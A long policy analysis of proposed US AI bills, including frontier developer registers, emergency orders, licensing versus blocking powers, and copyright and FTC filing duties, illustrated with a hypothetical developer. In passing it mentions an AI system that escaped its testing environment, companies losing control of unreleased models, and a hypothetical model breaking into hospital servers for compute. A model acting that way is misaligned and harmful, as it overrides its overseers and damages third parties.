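Violating the other duties in section 4, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A year without a safety framework could therefore cost Larkspur $365 million. A year without a statement would cost it $3.65 million, which is less than 0.4% of the $1 billion that a company must have spent on AI over three years before it has to register.

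A difference makes sense because a missing address does less harm than a hidden accident, and because the filing penalty also applies to honest mistakes. Larkspur would owe $10,000 a day for an error in its list of owners even if it believed the list was correct, whereas a false statement in its public report on a model is a breach only if Larkspur knew it was false. But a rich company that wanted to hide an investor could easily afford the fine.

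The government might seek the larger penalty, which applies to any developer that "violates this section", because the filing rule is part of the same section. Larkspur would probably win by arguing that Congress chose a specific penalty for late filing and that courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one.

The general clause also lets the attorney general ask for an injunction. A judge could order Larkspur to file, and perhaps to stop operating its models until it filed. This is the closest the register comes to stopping a model, and Larkspur could get the order lifted by submitting the form and paying the fee.

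### A company that crosses the line in March

Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law two years ago. Larkspur already sells one frontier model, has revenue well above the minimum of $50 million, and has spent $980 million on AI development over the past 36 months. On 17 March it pays a $40 million computing bill for its next training run, which takes the total past $1 billion.

Nothing changes that day, because the bill measures a company's size on the first day of each month. If the total is still at least $1 billion on 1 April, Larkspur becomes a large frontier developer and has 90 days, until 30 June, to file. Until then, it can train the new model and keep selling the old one without filing. It must also publish its first safety framework and hire its first auditor by the same deadline.

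Larkspur owes $140,000 if it files its statement two weeks late, but it could owe up to $14 million if it publishes its safety framework two weeks late.

In October, Larkspur releases the new model. By then it has to publish a report about the model on its website, as every frontier developer would, but its register entry stays the same. Its next statement is due a year after the first, unless its owners or other details change sooner.

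If the act had not become law until February of the same year, the one-year period would end after the 90-day period, and Larkspur would have until the following February to file.

### Safety frameworks, auditors and licensed assessors

Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Every year, an independent auditor would check whether each developer had followed its framework. A company that failed the audit would stay on the register, so being listed would not be a sign of approval.

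"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). While the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, the IVO would judge whether its precautions are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months and could recommend corrections, but it could not prohibit a release.

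An IVO would need a licence from the Under Secretary, who could refuse it and would have to revoke it in certain cases, for example if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry. The bill therefore creates a licensing system for assessors but not for developers.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill text on LegiScan. An order could apply to particular users or purposes, an option that S.5616 did not give its under secretary.

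The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

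Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkspur on 1 September. Larkspur has until 11 September to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If Larkspur asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 11 October to decide. The provisional order expires on 16 October, so the Secretary may have only five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order issued on 12 October would run until 10 January.

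Courts could review the order before it became final only on constitutional grounds. Once it was final, Larkspur could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

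An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer, so the register would be useful. For a large developer, officials would have an address and three contacts. They would have no such record for smaller frontier developers, which do not have to register but could still receive an order.

The order must also identify the model, and the register would not help officials do that. They would have to rely on the reports that developers publish when they release models. For unreleased models, they could use the risk summaries that large developers must send the Under Secretary, normally every three months. An IVO, which only the very large developers must hire, would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

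### Where the clause came from

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released seven weeks earlier, did not include the register. Its frontier oversight sections do not require anyone to file a statement. They would have let the director of CAISI charge large developers fees, but for the cost of oversight in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state laws, called the developer disclosure programmes in New York and Illinois the most notable state measures that the draft left out.

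The sponsors made the rest of the oversight stricter too. The draft gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, and the bill gives them 72 hours. Under the draft, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had seven days to tell the attorney general, who could seek fines or an injunction. The draft did not provide for emergency orders, and its main oversight sections would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so the register would remain unless Congress repealed it.

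The new clause closely follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both list the same kinds of required information in the same order, and both require early renewal when a company transfers a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

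The House bill appears to borrow the phrase "in whole or in part" from New York's rule, which applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in New York State". That wording sets the state law's geographical reach. The House bill omits the name of the state, which leaves "in whole or in part" with no obvious purpose.

| Subject | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
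|---|---|---|
| Where companies file | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Grace period for newly large companies | None | At least 90 days |
| Regular renewal | Every two years | Every year |
| Contents | Listed items, and anything else the office requires | Listed items |
| What the fees pay for | Administering the whole act | Running the register |
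| Penalty | $1,000 a day, which the office can impose after a hearing | $10,000 a day, which an attorney general must sue to collect |
| Published list | Yes, without contact details | Yes, without contact details |
| Power to refuse a filing | None stated | None |

The difference in contents could matter most in practice, because New York's office can demand more than the listed items. It could ask companies to name their models, which would turn a register of companies into a register of models. The Under Secretary could decide the form of the federal statement but would have no clear authority to add such questions.

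The House sponsors also left out New York's wording that the daily fine for not filing comes "in addition to any other penalty" under that state's act. The omission would help Larkspur argue that it owes only $10,000 a day under the federal clause.

The sponsors may have worked from the Illinois law instead. Illinois enacted it in July 2026, shortly before they introduced their bill. Like the federal bill, it requires large developers to file a statement and renew it every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits are also similar. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a duty to publish a redacted audit report within 30 days and to keep the full report until five years after the model is withdrawn, and the FRONTIER Act sets the same periods. The Illinois penalty for failing to file is at most $1,000 a day, according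 to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so the sponsors did not take the higher federal figure from either state.

### How the sponsors presented it

Section 4(k) uses the word "registration" only in its heading, and the clause itself refers to a disclosure statement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states more plainly that large developers would "register with the Under Secretary", who would maintain a "public registry". It lists the New York and Illinois laws among the targets of the bill's preemption clause, so the federal register would probably replace the state ones.

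All six sponsors commented on the bill in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but none mentioned the register. They talked about transparency, independent assessment and incident reporting. Erin Houchin cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". The register would not have revealed that incident, though the 72-hour reporting rule might have. Scott Franklin came closest to discussing the register, praising the sponsors for basing coverage on AI spending so that smaller companies would not waste time on red tape.

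His argument is stronger for audits, which are expensive, than for a short form. The register leaves out companies that have trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years, though training alone can cost far less. Renting ten thousand chips at an assumed $2 an hour each for the nearly four months needed to reach the 10^26 threshold would cost about $56 million. Officials are also less likely to have heard of such a company than of OpenAI or Google, which they could find without a register. The sponsors could have required every frontier developer to file a statement and only the large ones to undergo audits.

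## Federal power to approve or block models in the bills of late 2026

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 let officials stop a dangerous model only by emergency order. By early December, Congress had three newer proposals to consider: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

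### Why the MONITOR Act is a licensing system

Suppose a developer has done all the testing the law requires, but the regulator is short of staff and has neither approved the model nor objected to it by the planned release date. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to postpone the release. Under the SAFE AI Act draft or the revised FRONTIER Act, it could go ahead, because stopping it would require a decision by officials.

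Under the MONITOR Act, Larkspur therefore loses sales for every week a decision is delayed, so it has good reason to send its evidence early. Under the other two bills, Larkspur loses nothing if officials are slow, and the public bears the risk that an unexamined model is dangerous.

The rule also affects what a court could do. Larkspur can ask a judge to overturn an order blocking its model. If an official never answers its application, however, a judge can order the agency to decide but will rarely dictate the decision, so Larkspur could win its case and still be refused.

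In practice the gap might be narrower, because few companies would want to launch a product while officials were still objecting and then withdraw it weeks later.

The MONITOR Act would rely on IVOs, the private assessors, to evaluate models. Schiff (2026) had favoured a similar approach in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, three months before he announced the bill. He described independent monitors inside AI companies, who would evaluate and report risks, as one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and he wanted Congress to make every company accept them.

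Relying on IVOs is riskier when models need a licence, because releases may have to wait until the regulator has licensed the assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on Trahan's original bill, shows how much work licensing assessors involves. The new under secretary would have had to write rules on applications, conflicts of interest, minimum standards for assessments and the loss of a licence, yet the bill created the post in a single line among its definitions. If that work ran late under the revised FRONTIER Act, developers could still release models without an assessment. Under the MONITOR Act, the same delay could hold up every new model in the country, unless the approval requirement started only when enough assessors were ready.

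Hashim and colleagues do not say whether the MONITOR Act includes a deadline for approving a model, a route of appeal, a fine or a start date. The deadline would matter most, because if approval became automatic after, say, 60 days, the licence would be close to the power to block in S.5616.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026) calls this practice a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The administration had not published its framework, so a statute would at least let developers know the rules.

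### The SAFE AI Act: government testers and binding standards

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. If Larkspur wanted its own engineers to use the model from August, two months before customers could, the evaluators would start before August under the SAFE AI Act, unlike under S.5616.

Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is much stricter than S.2938, which required testing but set no standard that models had to meet. It is also closer to a licence than a power to block alone would be, since a developer that released a model below the standard would break the law even if the Secretary did nothing.

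American carmakers work under a comparable system. They certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and sell them without asking permission, and the regulator can order a recall if they were wrong. The difference is that federal inspectors do not test each new car model in the factory. Under S.2938, an unfinished test might hold up a launch, in which case the evaluators could delay a release without the Secretary blocking it.

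The draft also covers model development, not just release. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They think it would in effect let CAISI ban AI research done without human participation.

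No earlier proposal had anything like this. Even the stricter form of licence that Altman suggested in 2023 would have let a company train as fast as it liked once it had permission. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, the company would "specify" the bounds as well as keep to them, so their effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject a bound that was too loose. Capability growth is also hard to measure. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but a company that found a more efficient algorithm could stay within it and still progress quickly.

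Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Larkspur's model broke into a hospital's idle servers to get more computing power for a task, the hospital could sue Larkspur even though the company never intended the break-in. The rule would apply whether or not an official had tried to block the model.

In announcing the outline, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations, due process for developers, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get the emergency authority almost immediately after enactment, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the main rules would start in September 2028. Larkspur could therefore release a model in October 2027 without meeting any federal standard,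 and only an emergency order could stop it.

Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Some of it is probably unavoidable, because CAISI would have to write the standards and hire people who could test models against them. But the sponsors could make the simpler duties take effect sooner, since a company needs much less than 18 months to notify the government that it has begun training a model.

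### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. IVOs would evaluate models, and the government could block a dangerous one. Without a federal standard to apply, an official who wanted to block Larkspur's release would have to show why this particular model was too dangerous. Larkspur would have more freedom to choose its own precautions but less certainty about what might get its model blocked.

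It is less clear whether Trahan kept the original bill's public register of large developers. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a register or an advance notice in any of the three proposals. This is weak evidence that Trahan removed the clause, since a short article on powers to block models could easily leave out a filing duty with a $10,000-a-day penalty.

The revision no longer displaces stronger state laws. If Trahan kept the federal registration clause, a large developer might now have to file in New York and Illinois as well, with different renewal dates and fees. If the clause was dropped, the state registers would be the only ones.

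### Early access without a veto

Two other Senate proposals of 2026 would give the government access to models before their public release. The AI Safety Board bill would require federal access 45 days before release, which for Larkspur means 28 August. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require access 21 days before release and create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The different access periods and board names suggest that these are separate bills.

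Warner's bill is the only one of these late proposals with a register of models. It would work like this for Larkspur:

1. By 21 September, Larkspur gives the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it.
2. The agency makes the model available on a secure test-bed. Companies that run critical infrastructure, and those that build or maintain their information systems, can test what the model might do to those systems. Researchers and other federal agencies can use the test-bed too.
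3. The agency shares guidance on the security threats, which Larkspur may ignore.
4. Larkspur registers the model with NIST, the federal measurement agency.
5. On 12 October, Larkspur releases the model.

Nobody in this sequence can prohibit the release. The agency might discover in September that the model can shut down a power station, and Larkspur could still launch it in October. The wait would still be useful, because the power company could repair its software before criminals had the model. Three weeks may be enough to fix one flaw in an ordinary business system, but it is a short time for a power station, where operators often have to wait for a planned shutdown to change anything.

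NIST would have 90 days from enactment to set up the register. NIST's rules would have to let a company contest the need to register, and let it attest that it had submitted the model to the test-bed. Warner did not specify whether the public could see the register or what else an entry would contain. Unlike the original FRONTIER register, this one would show officials which models were on the market.

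Companies that fail to register face no fine. The penalty of at least $100,000 a day applies only to those that fail to give the National Security Agency access on time. Warner directed the attorney general to enforce the whole section, so a court might order Larkspur to register, but Larkspur would owe no fine for not having registered.

The fine for late access accrues for every day that the model is on the market without the agency's "voluntary security guidance", and the agency has no deadline for issuing that guidance. Suppose Larkspur gives access on 28 September, a week late, and launches on 12 October as planned. On 2 November, the attorney general sends notice of the violation, and Larkspur has until 9 November to remedy it by withdrawing the model. If Larkspur keeps selling the model and the guidance still hasn't arrived, it owes at least $2.8 million by 9 November, and the total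 keeps growing until the agency issues the guidance.

A company that had published its weights could not use the seven days, because it could not withdraw the copies. The rule is therefore harsher on open-weight developers, though they can avoid the problem by giving access on time.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop tests for dangerous capabilities and write best practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and the risk from a company's own employees, but it would have no role in decisions about individual models. Some members would come from AI companies and could not take part in votes that directly benefited their employers. The Board would hold its first meeting within 120 days of enactment but would have no deadline for its tests. The access rule has no start date, so it would normally take effect on enactment, and developers would at first have to judge for themselves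 whether their models were dangerous enough to be covered.

### The Senate negotiators' draft and the Cantwell framework

In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The bill would also impose on AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based mainly on Senate aides, states that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Developers could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court, whereas S.5616 provided only for appeals inside the Commerce Department.

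The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who ran the tests would affect how often the government used its power. An agency that ran its own tests could block a model on evidence it trusted, instead of relying on the developer's results and perhaps learning of a danger only after release. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three December proposals would override a stronger state law. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September.

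Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" risks from AI.

| Proposal | Who tests before release | If officials do nothing by the release date | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developer must wait | Yes |
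| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Developer may release a model that meets federal standards | Yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Developer may release | Yes |
| Warner's bill | Infrastructure companies, researchers and agencies, on a federal test-bed | Developer may release after 21 days' access and registration | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided in September | Developer may release | Yes, subject to challenge in federal court |

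### The case for and against approval

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. They argued that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that their voluntary commitments covered only what the companies allowed. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and independent evaluators to examine models before both internal and external deployment.

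The coalition did not ask that models be approved before release, and the SAFE AI Act would meet most of its demands without such approval. But the coalition's complaint about secrecy is also an argument for licensing. An official can block a model only after learning that something is wrong with it, so a power to block will often go unused if companies hide their failures. A licensing agency can withhold approval until it has the evidence.

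Celeste Maloy made a version of this argument when the SAFE AI Act outline came out, saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Maloy's own bill puts less of that burden on the developer than a licence would, since the Secretary would have to intervene to block a model. It makes up for this by using government testers, who would not have to rely on what the company chose to send.

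Hashim and colleagues rated the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, even though the MONITOR Act is the one with a licensing requirement. That seems right, leaving aside the 18-month delay. Approval does little good if the assessor misses the danger, and a standard that binds every developer can do more good than a permission granted on weak evidence. The ranking is less clear for open-weight models, where a mistake is permanent and the extra weeks of waiting could matter a lot.

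Industry objections have focused on the information developers would have to hand over. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that audits and data-sharing requirements in the June draft of the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern applies with more force to the later bills, because Warner's would give an intelligence agency access to model weights and the SAFE AI Act would put federal employees inside the company. Neither provision depends on a licence, so Hedger's objection supports protecting the information carefully under any of these systems, but gives no particular reason to prefer blocking to approval.

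Staffing is a more serious problem for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about another proposal, noted that private assessors would have to build their businesses from nothing. It suggested that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might test models faster and more independently itself. This argument supports the SAFE AI Act's choice of testers over the MONITOR Act's. But five companies can release many models in a year, and the agency would have to compete with them to hire testers.

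The institute also thought that liability for severe harms would make the other obligations effective, but that the hardest part was turning this principle into a workable legal standard. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have tried to write such a standard. A court applying it would have to decide whether a model's action was "unintended" if Larkspur had seen the model do something similar in testing and released it anyway.

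## Filing duties for copyright, training data and foreign developers

Members of Congress have also proposed filing duties for AI developers in bills on copyright, consumer protection and product liability. The filings would give officials the names of developers, sometimes before a model's release, though most of the sponsors were not trying to find dangerous models. One of these bills got further in the Senate than any of the frontier bills.

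### Notices to the Register of Copyrights

In April 2024, more than two years before he announced the MONITOR Act, then-House member Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help artists and writers find out whether AI companies had used their work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* (2024) would have required anyone who created or significantly altered a training dataset for a generative AI system to notify the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The notice would have included a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works in the dataset and, if the dataset was public, its web address. It would have been due 30 days before consumers got access to the system, which is 12 September for Larkspur's 12 October release. The Register would have published every notice in an online database.

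US copyright protects almost any original text or photograph from the moment someone makes it, so a dataset collected from the web could contain billions of protected works. Schiff's bill left the Register of Copyrights to decide how much detail a filing needed. The Register would have had 180 days after the law took effect to issue regulations, but companies with systems already on the market would have had to file within 30 days. The penalty would have been at least $5,000, with no maximum, and the bill did not specify who would impose it.

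Schiff, by then a senator, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a revised version on 10 February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, covers only works on file with the Copyright Office, but it requires a summary of each one. Companies with existing models would have 30 days after the regulations are issued to file a notice. A company that launched a new model in the first few months could still have to file one before the Register had designed the form.

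The deadline is the most important change for frontier models. Under the CLEAR Act, a notice is due 30 days before a model's release or first commercial use, even if that use is inside the company. If Larkspur's engineers start using the model in their paid work on 1 August, and this counts as commercial use, Larkspur must file by 2 July. The sponsors' summary, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), mentions only public release.

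An official worried about dangerous capabilities might therefore learn quite early that Larkspur had a new model, though this would depend on the Register's form, because neither bill requires the notice to name the model or give its release date. The official would learn almost nothing about what the model could do. A list full of virology textbooks would suggest that the model could provide information about pathogens, but not whether it would help an amateur grow one. The list would also omit some worrying sources, such as old federal weapons research, because US government documents generally have no copyright. Both bills also cover only models that generate expressive material such as text and images, which arguably excludes a model that designs proteins.

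The CLEAR Act sets no minimum model size, so a student who trained a small image generator on album covers and shared it with a friend would have to file the same notice as Larkspur. Officials looking for frontier models would have to search through the notices for small models too.

Copyright owners, not officials, would enforce the CLEAR Act by suing developers that failed to file. An owner would first have to show that the developer had used the work, which is the fact the notice is meant to disclose. A court could impose at least $5,000 for each failure to file, up to $2.5 million a year, and the money would go to the Copyright Office. That cap is below the $3.65 million that a company would owe for going unregistered for a year under the FRONTIER Act. The court could also order the developer to stop using the work until it filed. Larkspur could not easily remove one novel from a finished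 model, so such an order might force it to withdraw the model until it filed.

Schiff called the bill a step towards ensuring fair compensation for creators. It does not provide for payments to them, but copyright owners who found their work on the list could use that information to negotiate or sue for infringement. The bill's 34 endorsers include the Authors Guild and the Recording Industry Association of America, but no AI safety groups.

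The 2024 bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day Schiff introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* lists no later action. The CLEAR Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to Policy Soup's bill-tracking page *CLEAR Act*.

### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Don Beyer, who later sponsored the SAFE AI Act, began with a similar concern about copyright but moved towards national security. In December 2023, he and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* in the House. Its findings cite three copyright lawsuits against AI companies, along with inaccurate and biased AI answers on subjects such as health and lending. The bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, nine months to decide what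 developers had to submit to it and what they had to publish. Some of the information would have appeared on a central FTC web page.

The 2023 version covered foundation models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, which are low thresholds for a chatbot. But its definition of a foundation model also required that the model perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model had to meet both tests, so a popular but harmless translation model would have been exempt.

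Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, replaced this test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which they introduced on 26 March. A company would have to file if its model met any one of four conditions:

- strong performance, or the potential for it after easy changes, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumers or civil rights
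- more than 10 million monthly users
- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- training compute above the 10^26 threshold, including later fine-tuning

A dangerous model with a hundred users would now be covered, but the FTC might not learn how capable it was unless the company filed. The compute condition helps because a company can calculate its total compute and cannot plausibly claim to have misjudged it.

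The sponsors also dropped the copyright findings and a reference to helping copyright owners. They expanded the subjects on which companies would report test results to include nuclear and radiological weapons, national security and threats to critical infrastructure. The 2026 version would require the FTC to ask for this kind of information, not just consider asking, as in the 2023 version.

Officials would learn far more from Larkspur's filing than from the FRONTIER Act's register. The filing would include the model's release date, its foreseen risks, the computing power used to train it and its results on standard benchmarks. But a benchmark is usually a set of questions with known answers, so it can show that a model can answer virology questions without showing how far the model would help a biology graduate towards a pathogen, which S.5616's evaluation was meant to measure. Larkspur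 would have to disclose an alarming finding from its private red team only to the extent that the finding counted as a foreseen risk.

Companies could also redact whatever was necessary to protect public safety or national security, with a brief justification. They could redact both what they submit to the FTC and what they publish, so Larkspur might try to withhold its results on biological weapons from the government. The FTC could reply that a file it keeps confidential needs no redactions, but the sponsors could have avoided this dispute by allowing redactions only in the public version.

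The bill's widest gap is its exemption for any "fully open-source model", a term the sponsors did not define. If the term includes every model with public weights, the FTC would get no filings about these models, which cannot be withdrawn once released. The bill also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because it covers companies that provide a model or its services to others.

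The burden on developers would be fairly light. The FTC would have to let them comply through a system card or model card, which many developers already publish with a new model. The bill sets no new fine and relies on the FTC's existing penalties, which in 2025 could exceed $50,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted as a separate violation. The FTC could penalize a developer for failing to disclose but could not block a model because of what the disclosure revealed.

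The FTC would have a year to write the filing rules, which would apply 90 days later. The 2023 version authorized $10 million for the work in fiscal year 2025 and $3 million a year after that, but the 2026 version authorizes no funding.

Both versions went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* shows no action on the first version after its referral. The second will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law.

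### S.3312: reports from the companies that use AI

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced S.3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, with four colleagues on 15 November 2023. Thune wanted rules to protect consumers and "limit government intervention", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill from Thune, Capito, Wicker ramps up AI innovation, accountability*. The bill mostly regulates deployers, the companies that put an AI system to use. This approach resembles the precision regulation that IBM's Christina Montgomery had recommended six months earlier.

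The original text, in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), calls a system "high-impact" if a developer built it specifically for decisions on people's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. The decisions must also pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. The deployer would submit a report to the Secretary of Commerce before using the system and every year afterwards, describing the system's purpose, the data it processes and the tests the deployer had run.

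Stricter rules would apply to "critical-impact" systems, which pose the same kind of risk and identify people by their biometric data without consent, manage critical infrastructure or make criminal justice decisions. A deployer would have to assess the risks at least 30 days before making such a system public and report within 90 days of finishing the assessment, so the report could come up to 60 days after release. The bill expressly bars the Secretary from using a review of that report to prohibit a public release.

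The Secretary would also write testing standards for critical-impact systems, and deployers would certify that they met them, much as carmakers do. The penalty for a violation could reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The Secretary could also ban a company from deploying a critical-impact system if it violated the rules intentionally, such as by withholding a report, even if the system was relatively safe. Officials could not use this power against a company that met the standards and filed honestly, even if its system worried them.

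Larkspur would probably file nothing about its frontier model, because it built the model for general use and leaves decisions about loans or power stations to its customers. It would have to give some of those customers, but not the government, information about the model's training data, architecture and known risks.

A bank's report on its lending system would, however, identify any outside AI system it relied on. Officials could compare these reports to find out which lenders depended on Larkspur's model, and warn them if it turned out to have a serious flaw. None of the frontier bills would provide this information. But deployers could withhold confidential business information, and a bank might consider its supplier's name confidential.

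The Senate Commerce Committee later rewrote the bill. Under the new text, deployers would report mainly on how they manage risk, and the listed contents of a report no longer include outside systems. A system also counts as high-impact if a company deploys it for one of the listed decisions, regardless of what the developer intended. A bank that used Larkspur's general-purpose model to decide on loans could therefore have to report, but it might not have to name the model's developer.

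The committee approved this version on 31 July 2024 and reported it to the full Senate on 18 December, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*. By then the bill had eight sponsors, four from each party. It lapsed 16 days later without a floor vote.

### Foreign developers and their agents

The U.S. Senate's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act* (2025), or AI LEAD Act, would bar foreign developers from offering an AI system in the United States until they name an agent there to accept court papers. Serving papers on a company abroad can otherwise be slow and difficult. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, the same day as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. The AI LEAD Act is mainly about product liability and would give people harmed by AI a federal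 right to sue, as Hawley had proposed in May 2023.

The developer would send the attorney general its legal name and address, the agent's details and the agent's written acceptance, and would report any change within 15 days. The attorney general would keep a public registry of agents. A developer that named no agent could not deploy any AI system in the United States, and the attorney general could seek an injunction to stop it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* gives this as the only remedy, and the bill sets no fine for failing to register.

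An official might learn from this registry that a company in Toronto offers some kind of AI to Americans, but not whether it is a frontier model or a chess program, because the bill covers nearly any software that makes predictions or recommendations. Larkspur, an American company, would not appear. The bill does not define "foreign developer", so a foreign laboratory might avoid registering by using an American subsidiary, the same loophole as in S.5616's customer checks.

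An injunction would also do little about a foreign model whose weights were already public. The bill's liability rules might have more effect, because an American company that runs the model can be liable in place of a developer the court cannot reach. Such a company would have good reason to check the registry before offering a foreign model to customers.

In the U.S. Senate text of Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft, Title VII comes after her copy of the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme and contains three sections with the same headings as the AI LEAD Act's registration rules. The draft would also require public companies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many jobs they had cut, created or left unfilled because of AI, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

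Blackburn's draft has no bill number. The AI LEAD Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act*.

### Compared with a frontier register

| Bill | Filed with | Deadline | Public? | Penalty for not filing | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (2024) | Register of Copyrights | 30 days before consumers get access | Yes | At least $5,000 | House committee; lapsed |
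| CLEAR Act (2026) | Register of Copyrights | 30 days before release or commercial use | Yes | At least $5,000 per failure, up to $2.5 million a year; injunction | Senate committee |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (2023) | FTC | Left to the FTC | Partly | Existing FTC penalties | House committee; lapsed |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (2026) | FTC | Before commercial deployment, with later updates | Partly | Existing FTC penalties | House committee |
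| S.3312, as introduced (2023) | Secretary of Commerce | Before deployment and yearly (high-impact); within 90 days of an assessment (critical-impact) | No public list | Up to $300,000 or twice the transaction's value | Reported to the full Senate, as amended; lapsed |
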